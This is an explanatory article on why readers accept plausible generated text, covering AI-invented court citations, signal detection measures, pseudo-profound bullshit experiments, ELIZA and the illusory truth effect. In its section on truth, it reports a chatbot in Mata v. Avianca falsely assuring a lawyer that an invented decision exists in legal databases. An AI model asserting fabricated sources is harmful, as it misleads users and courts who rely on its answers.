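# Why people accept plausible-sounding generated text, and how to evaluate it

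## What it means to accept a plausible text, and how acceptance is measured

Generated text comes from a procedure with no guarantee that anyone meant it or checked it. The procedure may be a small program that puts random words into sentence patterns, or a language model, which developers train to continue text and usually train further to give answers that people approve of. Readers accept such a text when they treat it as meaningful, true, or good enough to act on. Psychologists were studying the habits behind acceptance well before chatbots existed. People find meaning in empty sentences, take easy reading as a sign of truth, and think up reasons for claims they were simply given.

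A lawsuit against the insurer State Farm produced a well-documented example in 2025. Michael Wilner, a former magistrate judge, was settling a dispute over evidence as special master, an outsider whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. The plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief. The ABA Journal quotes him as saying he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities that they cited". When he looked up the decisions to learn more, he could not find two of them. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, according to Legal Newsline, and at least two of the decisions did not exist.

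In his order for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner traced the error to an outline that a lawyer at the firm Ellis George had made with AI tools and sent to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates. They worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had been used, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. Wilner checked them because the brief interested him, not because he was suspicious, and a busier reader might have copied them into a ruling. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a similar case in Mississippi, where a federal court issued a restraining order that cited a non-existent appellate decision and quoted invented legislative text after a law clerk had used a generative AI tool.

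### Meaningful, plausible, true, faithful

A text is meaningful, roughly, if it claims something definite enough that a reader could say what would make it false. The State Farm brief was meaningful in this sense. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, point out that a scrambled list of buzzwords is nonsense, while the same buzzwords in grammatical order imply that somebody wanted to communicate something. Grammar alone can therefore make a meaningless text seem meaningful.

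A document can also fail to make sense as a whole even when each of its sentences does. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed what the court's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* called "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations". One of these opinions, "Varghese", opens with a claim for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Judge Castel called the opinion's legal analysis gibberish, in a description reprinted in Above the Law's *ChatGPT lawyers get slap on the wrist from court* (2023).

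A claim is plausible to a reader if it fits what they already believe is possible, so the same paragraph can be plausible to a layman and absurd to a specialist. Invented legal citations, however, are plausible to specialists too. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court documents containing AI errors, explained in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations are easy to imitate because they always follow the same format, and that no lawyer knows every past case. A claim that fits a well-informed reader's knowledge is more likely to be true than one that conflicts with it, but plausible claims can still be false, and many true claims sound unlikely.

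Whether a claim is true depends on something outside the text, here whether a court ever issued the decision. More text from the same source does not settle it. When asked whether "Varghese" was real, the chatbot in the *Mata* case answered that it "does indeed exist" and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contain it, according to the law firm Proskauer. That answer was also meaningful and plausible, but a search of either database would have shown that it was false.

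Faithfulness applies only to explanations. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced an output, whether or not it sounds convincing. If a student copies the right answer to a physics problem from a neighbour and then writes out a correct derivation, the derivation is an unfaithful account of how the student got the answer. Readers can't easily judge faithfulness because they see the explanation and not the process. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found that people rated an explanation written afterwards by a second model as more helpful for seeing how an answer came about than the working text of the model that gave the answer. That working text may not have been faithful either.

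### Rationalisation and confabulation

People give unfaithful explanations too, often without meaning to deceive. Rationalisation means constructing reasons for a claim or choice after adopting it or receiving it from someone else, so the reasons did not produce it. Confabulation means sincerely reporting reasons or memories that did not play the part one claims they did.

Suppose a lawyer takes a precedent from a colleague's outline without reading it, and a judge later asks why she relied on it. She then comes up with two decent arguments for its relevance. She has rationalised her choice, though the arguments may be good and the precedent may fit. If she tells the judge, and believes, that these arguments led her to pick the precedent, she is confabulating. If she tells him so while remembering that she copied it, she is lying. If she had instead read the decision and misunderstood it,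 she would have made an ordinary error, because her belief about the case would be false but her account of how she formed it would be true.

To lie, a person must have a belief about what is true and try to mislead others about it. Pennycook and colleagues start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who contrasts lying with bullshit, his technical term for talk that aims to impress without concern for whether it is true. A person can produce bullshit without any view of the facts. Confabulation differs from both because the confabulator cares about the truth but is mistaken about his or her own history.

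The distinction between an ordinary error and a rationalised claim matters when somebody tries to correct a belief. Showing that the reason behind an ordinary error is bad should correct it, but a rationalised claim may survive the loss of every reason its holder has offered, since it never rested on them. "Sincerely" is also hard to apply to a language model. For model output, we can ask instead whether the stated reasons are faithful, which requires no assumption about what the model believes.

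### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Charlotin's database held about 1,600 faulty court filings from 35 countries by mid-2026. We can learn almost nothing from this count about how well lawyers judge generated text, because nobody has counted the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing, or the correct citations that they accepted or rejected.

An experiment that reports only how often people accepted what they read does not show how well they told right outputs from wrong ones. A reader who accepts everything would get full marks on a test made up of right answers, while one who rejects everything would never fall for an error but would learn nothing from the text. Distinguishing these readers from a competent judge requires two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of right outputs a reader accepts. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong or empty outputs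 the same reader accepts.

Signal detection theory turns this pair into two more useful quantities. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for instance how well listeners tell a tone from silence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the calculations. The theory assumes that every output gives the reader some impression of rightness, and that the reader accepts the output if that impression is stronger than a personal threshold. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for wrong outputs and another for right outputs, which lies further up the scale if the reader can tell the two kinds apart at all. Because the curves overlap, any threshold accepts some wrong outputs or rejects some right ones.

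Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

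The formulas follow from placing the peak for wrong outputs at 0, the peak for right outputs at d′, and the threshold at k. The share of wrong outputs above the threshold is F, so z(F) = −k. The share of right outputs above it is H, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives c = k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. If d′ is 0, the reader cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. A negative c means the reader leans toward acceptance, and a positive c means the reader leans toward rejection.

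### A worked example

A hypothetical reader judges 200 outputs, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. Without help, the reader accepts 60 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, d′ is about 0.51 and c is 0. The reader can partly distinguish right outputs from wrong ones and has no bias toward accepting or rejecting them.

In a second condition, each output comes with something persuasive, such as a confident paragraph of reasons. The reader now accepts 80 of the right outputs and 63 of the wrong ones. The hit rate has risen by 20 points, and the paragraph would look like a success in a study that reported only this number. But z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.63) about 0.33, so d′ is still 0.51, while c has dropped to about −0.59. The reader is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In a third condition, a real check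 lets the reader accept the same 80 right outputs and only 20 wrong ones.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the outputs are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| With persuasion | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.51 | −0.59 | 58.5% | 75.7% |
| With a real check | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor substitute for d′. When right and wrong outputs are equally common, accuracy equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to a University of Birmingham handout on detection. In that case, persuasion lowers accuracy slightly, from 60% to 58.5%. When nine outputs in ten are right, the same persuasion raises it from 60% to 75.7%, even though the reader is no better at spotting errors and now accepts 63% of the wrong outputs instead of 40%. Being readier to accept outputs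 improves accuracy when the source is reliable but reduces it when the source is unreliable, so a study's accuracy figures depend partly on how many wrong answers the experimenters chose to include.

### Reading the numbers in practice

Studies have found each kind of change without the other. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt altered jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people under time pressure judged 69.6% of news headlines correctly, compared with 72.7% without it. Estimated discrimination fell from 1.44 to 1.17, while the tendency to call headlines true did not change. Making these readers more sceptical would not address their reduced ability to tell true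 headlines from false ones.

A single value of c can hide differences between kinds of claims, because a reader who is strict with one kind and lax with another may look neutral on average. One such difference is myside bias, a greater readiness to accept claims that suit one's own side, which *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists as a cause of false acceptance in addition to weak discrimination and a low threshold.

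The sign of c depends on which response the researchers count as "yes". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must refuse unsafe requests. It counts a refusal as "yes", so a low c means that the model refuses readily. Some authors also leave out the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

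d′ and c are fully separate measures only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov doubt that the widths are equal in many tasks, and researchers need graded confidence ratings, not just yes-or-no answers, to check. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because they make z infinite. A common correction for each kind of output is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the total number of outputs. For a reader who accepts all 200 outputs in the example, this gives a d′ of 0 and a c of about −2.58, which correctly indicates no discrimination and a strong bias toward accepting.

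Small samples are probably the more common problem. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs and independent judgements, a d′ of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.8. Many apparent differences between conditions will be no larger than this uncertainty.

Any experiment on acceptance therefore has to determine whether readers got better or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or only became more willing to accept outputs. With chatbot explanations, the result is hard to predict. Palod and colleagues found one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, while in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations from a language model helped people both accept right answers and recover from wrong ones. To distinguish the two effects, an experiment must have readers judge both right and wrong outputs,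 and someone must have independently established which are which. An experiment that shows people only empty or false text measures F but not H, so it cannot distinguish a reader who fails to notice the emptiness from one who readily accepts any text.

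## How readers find meaning in text that has none

In the first of the best-known experiments on empty text, Pennycook and colleagues showed students only sentences that a computer had put together from random buzzwords, and asked how profound each one was. Most students saw at least some profundity in them. They were probably reading as they normally do. Readers understand ordinary sentences by adding a good deal that the words leave out, and they do the same when nobody meant anything by the sentence.

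### From grammar to a rough reading

The computer-generated sentence "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" has a subject, a verb and an object in the usual places, so a reader can tell what is supposed to be acting on what before working out what any of it means. Because grammatical sentences nearly always come from a person with something to say, the reader looks for the message without first asking whether there is one.

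The philosopher Paul Grice described the assumption that guides this search. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people expect each other to cooperate when they talk. A cooperative speaker says enough but not too much, says only what they believe and have evidence for, stays relevant, and is clear. Listeners rely on this so heavily that when a remark seems to fall short, they look for a meaning that would make it cooperative. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by his car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply doesn't mention petrol, but the man takes it to mean that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be pointless.

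Readers can also find meaning in a sentence that has none. If they assume the author is trying to communicate, they may decide that the sentence is obscure because the thought is too deep for plain words. Pennycook and colleagues take this idea from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who wrote that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

Readers also fill gaps from memory. Someone who reads that Anna unpacked the picnic and that the beer was warm will assume, without being told, that the beer came with the picnic. An abstract sentence leaves much more to fill in. "Hidden meaning" might remind one reader of a poem that made sense only on the third reading, and that reader might then take "transforms" to describe how much better the poem seemed afterwards. The reader has supplied nearly all of this reasonable thought about poetry. Another reader might have thought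 of a religious icon or a mathematical proof.

Readers then stop searching for a meaning once they find one that roughly fits. Erickson and Mattson showed this in *From Words to Meaning* (1981) by asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Roughly four in five answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They made the mistake even when they read the question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. Moses is also an Old Testament figure with a famous story about water, which makes him similar enough to Noah for readers to miss the error. They notice it easily if the question names Nixon instead.

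The psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues call this kind of language processing "good enough". In one of their examples, people read "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Grammatically, Anna is dressing herself, yet many readers later say both that the baby played in the crib and that Anna dressed the baby. They have kept a first guess that the rest of the sentence rules out. This rarely does harm in conversation, because speakers seldom swap Moses for Noah and listeners can ask what somebody meant. But a random sentence has no correct reading to check a guess against, so readers can accept any interpretation that roughly matches the words.

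### Rating random sentences for profundity

Pennycook and colleagues took their ten sentences from two websites. One, Wisdom of Chopra, builds grammatical sentences from random words in the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a best-selling author on healing and spirituality. The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words that its author, Seb Pearce, compiled. A pattern such as noun, verb, adjective, noun can yield "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". This procedure makes the sentences grammatical without taking into account what the words mean together.

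In Study 1, 280 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo rated each sentence from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" (2) and "fairly profound" (3), and each of the ten sentences averaged above 2. Across all ten sentences, 18% of the students gave an average rating below 2 and 27% gave one above 3. More than a third of the students failed a check that they were reading the instructions, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

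The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems that each suggest a wrong answer. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten comes to mind first. Students who did better on this test gave the random sentences lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.33, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings. A vocabulary test predicted the ratings slightly better, at −0.37, perhaps because people who know exactly what words mean notice more easily when they don't fit together.

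### Lenient readers and undetected nonsense

Study 1 used only meaningless sentences. For the later studies, the researchers recruited American adults online and added sentences that people had written to mean something. These included tweets by Chopra that the researchers chose for their vagueness, motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

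| Study | Readers analysed | Random sentences | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72, pooled with tweets | pooled | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

In Study 2, the tweets scored only about 0.3 points higher than the random sentences, and people's scores for the two were very strongly correlated (r = 0.88). Motivational quotations scored higher than random sentences in both studies that included them, so readers as a group could tell those two apart to some extent.

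Readers differ partly in their general leniency, or acceptance bias. In Study 3, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane statements, and they also rated the vague sentences as more profound than the other participants did. In Study 4, ratings of random sentences correlated with ratings of real quotations at 0.43.

Pennycook and colleagues measured detection separately by subtracting each person's average rating of the vague sentences from their average rating of the quotations. This difference is roughly comparable to d′. In Study 3, it was larger for people who did well on a set of reasoning problems (r = 0.23). Study 4 had twice as many people and equal numbers of random sentences and quotations, and the correlation fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.19 among the 134 participants who did not report knowing who Chopra was. Better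 reasoners in Study 4 also gave slightly lower ratings to the real quotations. These studies therefore provide good evidence that careful thinkers are less impressed by random sentences, but only modest evidence that they are better at telling them apart from real quotations.

The comparison is also weak because the quotations use plain words about rain and rivers, while the random sentences use words like "consciousness" and "infinity". A reader who prefers proverbs to mysticism would get a high detection score without noticing that the mystical sentences are meaningless. Pennycook and colleagues write that the meaningful sentences should match the meaningless ones more closely.

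### Corporate nonsense beside real executives

Littrell's *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (2026) came closer to such a match. According to QOSHE's *New Research* (2026), Littrell kept the grammatical structure of quotations from Fortune 500 executives and filled in buzzwords from annual reports and industry publications. The results included "actualize a renewed level of swim-lane credentialing on a vertical landscape". Across four studies, 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada rated how much "business savvy" was expressed by generated statements mixed with real quotations. Insurance Business' *‘Corporate Bull----’* reports 20 generated statements and 10 real ones, whereas Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful* reports 10 of each for the first study.

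Littrell then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items the same people tend to rate alike. The generated statements formed one group and the real quotations another, so liking corporate nonsense is at least partly separate from liking corporate speech. But ratings of some real quotations (six, according to Chuniversiteit) followed the same pattern as ratings of the nonsense, and Littrell left those quotations out of the later analysis. This makes sense for building a clean scale, but it removes some of the hardest cases. Readers who are good at telling the remaining quotations from nonsense might do worse with everything executives say.

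Littrell's results support detection more strongly than Study 4 of Pennycook and colleagues did. People who were more impressed by the generated statements scored lower on fluid intelligence and open-minded thinking, and Insurance Business reports that this held after accounting for their ratings of real statements. They also did worse on tests in which they chose the best response to situations at work. In a replication with more highly educated employees, a taste for generated statements predicted worse decisions on these tests, while a taste for real ones predicted better decisions. General leniency would not easily explain these opposite relationships. However, the studies are correlational, and a multiple-choice test about the workplace doesn't directly measure how well someone does their job.

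It is less clear how impressed the typical worker was. Price, in *Don't Work Where Bullshit Is the Job*, gives the average rating as 1.82 out of 5 and calls this far higher than zero, but the lowest possible rating was 1, meaning no business savvy at all. QOSHE reports that 23% of participants in Study 2 saw "a good amount" of business savvy in the generated statements and 3% saw "a great deal". If those answers scored 4 and 5 and everyone else had given the minimum, the average would already be 1.81, so the average and the percentages probably come from different samples or measure different things. Either way, most workers seem to have been less impressed than Pennycook's students, though the two scales measured different qualities.

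### Vague text that seems personal

Readers find even more meaning in a vague sentence when they believe it is about them. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949 and retold by Pennycook and colleagues, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave introductory psychology students a personality questionnaire. A week later, each student received a personality sketch, but all the sketches contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Every student accepted at least 8 of the statements, and all of them rated the questionnaire as a good or perfect measure of personality. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or, after the showman P. T. Barnum, the Barnum effect.

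Forer's statements had meaning, and many were probably true, since most people do want others to like them. A student who agreed with that statement was right about herself but wrong to treat the fit as evidence that the questionnaire had worked, because the statement would have fitted her classmates equally well. A fairer test would give each student several personality sketches and ask her to pick out her own. If she couldn't, her agreement with it would be little evidence that the questionnaire had worked.

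Forer's students only had to recall occasions that matched a description. In conversation, people can also come to believe that the other side understands what they say. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the classic case in 1966. His program ELIZA searched the user's input for keywords, each of which had rules for splitting the sentence and rearranging the pieces. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program could take the words between "you" and "me", switch the pronouns, and print "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it used a remark such as "Please go on" or something the user had typed earlier.

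Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same repair Grice described, but for a program that had no purposes. Weizenbaum wrote that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he stressed that they themselves supplied the background knowledge and insight they attributed to it. His evidence was anecdotal, and he reported no rate at which users were taken in. But the program's rules were public, so there is no doubt that it lacked understanding.

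### Did the readers find any meaning?

Pennycook's participants had more encouragement to look for meaning than people usually get. In the instructions, the researchers said that they were interested in "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". They asked participants to "take a moment to think about what it might mean" before rating each one. A cooperative participant would conclude that the sentences meant something and that some of them were profound. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume that statements in a psychology study are meant to convey something, and that some scepticism about the source may protect people elsewhere.

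The rating scale also favored calling a sentence profound. Four of its five options were degrees of profundity, and none let readers call a sentence meaningless. Somebody clicking at random would average 3, which is higher than the students' 2.6. But the labels alone can't explain the ratings. In Study 3, participants gave mundane statements the lowest rating 80% of the time, so they were willing to use it when a sentence didn't seem profound to them.

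Those mundane ratings also show that the scale does not measure meaning. "Newborn babies require constant attention" has a clear meaning and scored close to the minimum. A high rating for a random sentence could come from a reader who had worked out a definite meaning or, as Sperber suggests, from one who had found none and took the difficulty for depth. The results don't distinguish these readers because nobody asked them to paraphrase the sentences. If ten readers had given ten unrelated paraphrases, it would have been fairly clear that the meaning came from the readers.

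*Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (Dalton, 2016) describes in detail how a reader found an interpretation. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting, asked who had said it, and still enjoyed it after learning that it came from a computer. Dalton explains that in Buddhism, "phenomena" can refer to the passing thoughts and emotions the mind attaches itself to, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He objects that the researchers labelled the sentences as bullshit in advance because of how a program produced them, without considering their effect on readers. He compares the sentences to Zen koans, riddles that can lead to insight without making literal sense, and argues that a fair test would allow minutes or even months of contemplation. He admits that he got nothing out of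 a sentence about a "high-frequency blossoming of interconnectedness" and the "quantum soup".

In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied that they had never denied that people could find meaning in the sentences, since their study depended on it. On Frankfurt's definition, whether a text is bullshit depends on how it was produced, so a reader's later insight cannot change that. They also thought Dalton's argument implied that if some random sentences rewarded thought, good reasoners should be less inclined to mark those sentences down. To test this, they compared the five highest-rated and the five lowest-rated random sentences from Study 2. The correlation between reasoning scores and profundity ratings was −0.36 for the high-rated sentences and −0.23 for the low-rated ones, the opposite of the predicted pattern.

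This counts only weakly against the view that reflective people saw deeper meanings that others had missed. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and not every measure followed the same pattern. The correlation with "need for cognition", or how much people say they enjoy thinking, was slightly weaker for the high-rated sentences. The ratings were also quick ones from an online survey, so they cannot show what happens after the long contemplation that Dalton recommends. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective readers may well find an interpretation but realise that they supplied it themselves, and so give the sentence no credit for it.

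Dalton and his critics disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. He reads "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as a claim about meditation, which is meaningful and may even be true. But that reading came from his knowledge of Buddhism. The program was equally likely to put "wholeness" next to some other verb, so the sentence prompted his thought but isn't evidence for it. This does no harm to someone who wants a subject for meditation, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn a fact, because readers who supply the content themselves can learn nothing from the sentence that they couldn't already have worked out.

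### From vague sentences to checkable answers

Most of what people ask language models for is less vague than the random sentences in these experiments. A chatbot's answer about a drug dose or a court case makes definite claims that can be true or false. Developers train the models on text that people wrote, largely to say something, so a charitable reading of the output usually recovers a sensible claim. We therefore cannot use those experiments to estimate how often readers accept wrong answers from a language model.

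Some readers may be more easily impressed by nonsense than others. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, ran three studies with 1,948 participants and found that people who saw truth in nonsensical scientific statements also tended to see depth in pseudo-profound ones. People with a stronger belief in science were more receptive to both kinds, so this receptivity is not just a taste for mysticism. Littrell stresses that it also depends heavily on the setting. In an interview with Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*, he describes a businessperson who laughs at "vibrational energies" but falls for a "customer differentiated value proposition" at work the next day. The two views are compatible, because receptivity to two kinds of nonsense can be correlated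 even if some people fall for only one. But all of these studies used nonsense, and none tested whether the same people also miss specific errors in otherwise sensible text.

There is good reason to expect a difference, because a reader can discover that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is empty by thinking about it, for instance by trying to restate it as a concrete claim. Littrell recommends this test to anyone who feels impressed by a company's message. An invented court decision would pass it easily. The special master in the State Farm case could have restated what the missing decisions supposedly held without learning that they did not exist.

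The Moses illusion is a better model for this kind of error than the random sentences are. The question about the ark is specific and its mistake is easy to check, but readers miss the wrong name because it fits the context. Language models often make similar mistakes, such as giving a wrong date in the right decade or attaching a real judge's name to a case that never happened, because their training favours words that fit the context. However, Erickson and Mattson's participants knew that the ark was Noah's and failed to use that knowledge, while people often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. Slower reading might help people who have the relevant knowledge, but anyone else needs another source.

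Grice's assumption is also harder to give up when the text is specific. Cooperative speakers say only what they have evidence for, so when a colleague cites a case and a page number, readers can reasonably infer that somebody has seen the page. A language model can produce the same kind of citation without anyone having seen the page, as happened with the invented "Varghese" decision. A chatbot's reply also looks relevant from the start because the user asked the question, whereas Pennycook's participants had to find a purpose for sentences presented without context. This could make people read chatbot replies more charitably than random sentences, though none of these experiments compared the two.

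## How ease, repetition and technical detail pass for truth and understanding

Readers who don't know enough to check a chatbot's answer can still judge it by how it reads. It may feel easy and familiar, or contain technical terms and the word "because", as a real explanation would. Psychologists have tested each of these cues, as well as the more basic possibility that people believe whatever they understand unless they make an effort to reject it.

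### Ease and repetition

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. *When Thinking Feels Difficult* (Schwarz, 2005) describes how this feeling can turn into belief. Familiar material is easier to read than new material, so people take easy reading as a sign that they have met a claim before, even if they don't remember doing so. They then assume that a claim they have met before probably has some truth to it.

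If Schwarz is right, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it more believable, even if it has nothing to do with the content. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that contrasted strongly or only moderately with the background. People were more likely to call a statement true when the contrast was strong. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that rhyme has a similar effect. "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed truer to people than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

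Most of the research concerns repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Few students would have known the answers. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of statements shown only once stayed level. Psychologists call the rise with repetition the illusory truth effect.

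The ratings rose for both true and false statements. In signal detection terms, repetition mainly lowers c, so readers accept claims more readily, while d′, their ability to tell true from false, stays about the same. Response times partly support this interpretation. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports an experiment in which 81 people judged one-word answers to questions. They read questions they had seen before faster and leaned towards accepting the answers to them. Repetition also seemed to help them gather evidence for "true" faster, but only when the analysis included the time spent reading the question.

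### How large the effect is, and what changes it

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported unusually large effects, which suggests that researchers left some weak or null results unpublished. After a correction for this, repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for repeated statements is higher than about 64% of the ratings for new ones.

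| Studies | Effect in standard deviations (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, after correction | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Participants first just read or heard the statements | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Participants first judged whether they were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| First exposure included a sign that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
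| First exposure included a sign that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

How readers first respond to a claim seems to matter most. If they judge its truth straight away, later repetition does little to make it seem truer, perhaps because judging it makes them recall what they know. This protection may wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, whether they came before the first reading or before the test. Telling participants after the first phase which specific statements were false worked better. Across seven results, they rated those statements as much less true than new ones. Plain labels had no reliable effect, though this finding rests on only five results.

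Most of these comparisons are between studies, which also differ in other ways. Most of the studies were not preregistered, and 139 of the 182 raised at least some concern about bias. But the studies with fewer problems gave similar results, so there is little doubt that repetition has an effect. The size of that effect for any particular kind of text is much less certain.

The effect of ease on belief may also depend on contrast. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites work by Dechêne and colleagues in which the effect appeared reliably only when people saw easy and difficult statements together. Language models write nearly everything smoothly, so ease may do little to make one sentence in a reply more believable than the next, though it could make the reply more believable than a badly written manual.

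### When readers know better

Repetition can make a false claim more believable even to people who know the right answer. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) report that people who had read that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots later found this claim more believable, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked directly. They did not fully use what they knew, much like the people who missed the wrong name in the question about Moses and the ark.

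Fazio and colleagues explained the result with a model in which ease comes first. If a statement feels easy enough, the reader answers "true" without consulting memory. In the rival model, the reader searches memory first and goes by ease only if the search fails. Let K be the probability that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease decides the answer, and G the probability that a reader who has to guess says "true". The probability of answering "true" to a false statement is then:

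Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose readers have a 0.9 chance of knowing that a claim is false (K) and a 0.5 chance of guessing "true" when they have nothing else to go on (G), and repetition raises the chance that they judge by ease (F) by 0.1. The ease-first model predicts that they will accept the falsehood 9.5 percentage points more often, while the knowledge-first model predicts an increase of only 0.5 points. Falsehoods that nearly everyone recognises as false are therefore the best test of which model is right.

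*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes such a test. In the first experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods, half of which they had seen before. Repetition raised acceptance of all three, but least for the implausible falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations, against 0.25 for the plausible ones and 0.37 for the true statements). A knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the ease-first model fitted them badly. When the researchers reanalysed seven older data sets, including those of Fazio and colleagues, improved versions of the two models fitted about equally well, so the older data do not show which model is better.

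In their second experiment, which is harder to interpret, a helpful hint before each statement made 126 students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but repetition had about the same effect with or without the hint. Knowledge probably weakens the illusory truth effect without removing it. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, note that the effect has appeared even with highly implausible statements. But repetition raises the ratings of absurd claims only slightly, and people who have seen "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" several times still think it is probably false.

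### Why the cue is often reasonable

Readers are sometimes right to believe a text more because it is easy to follow. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may merit a higher rating for truth. But readers notice the ease more readily than its source, so they can't easily discount the part that comes from a clear font or from having read the claim before.

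Repetition is often a good sign that a claim is true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, observe that there is only one true figure for the Great Pyramid's height but any number of false ones. Suppose ten people tell you the height and six get it wrong, each in a different way. You will hear the right figure four times and each wrong figure once, so the right figure will be the most familiar even though most of the people were mistaken.

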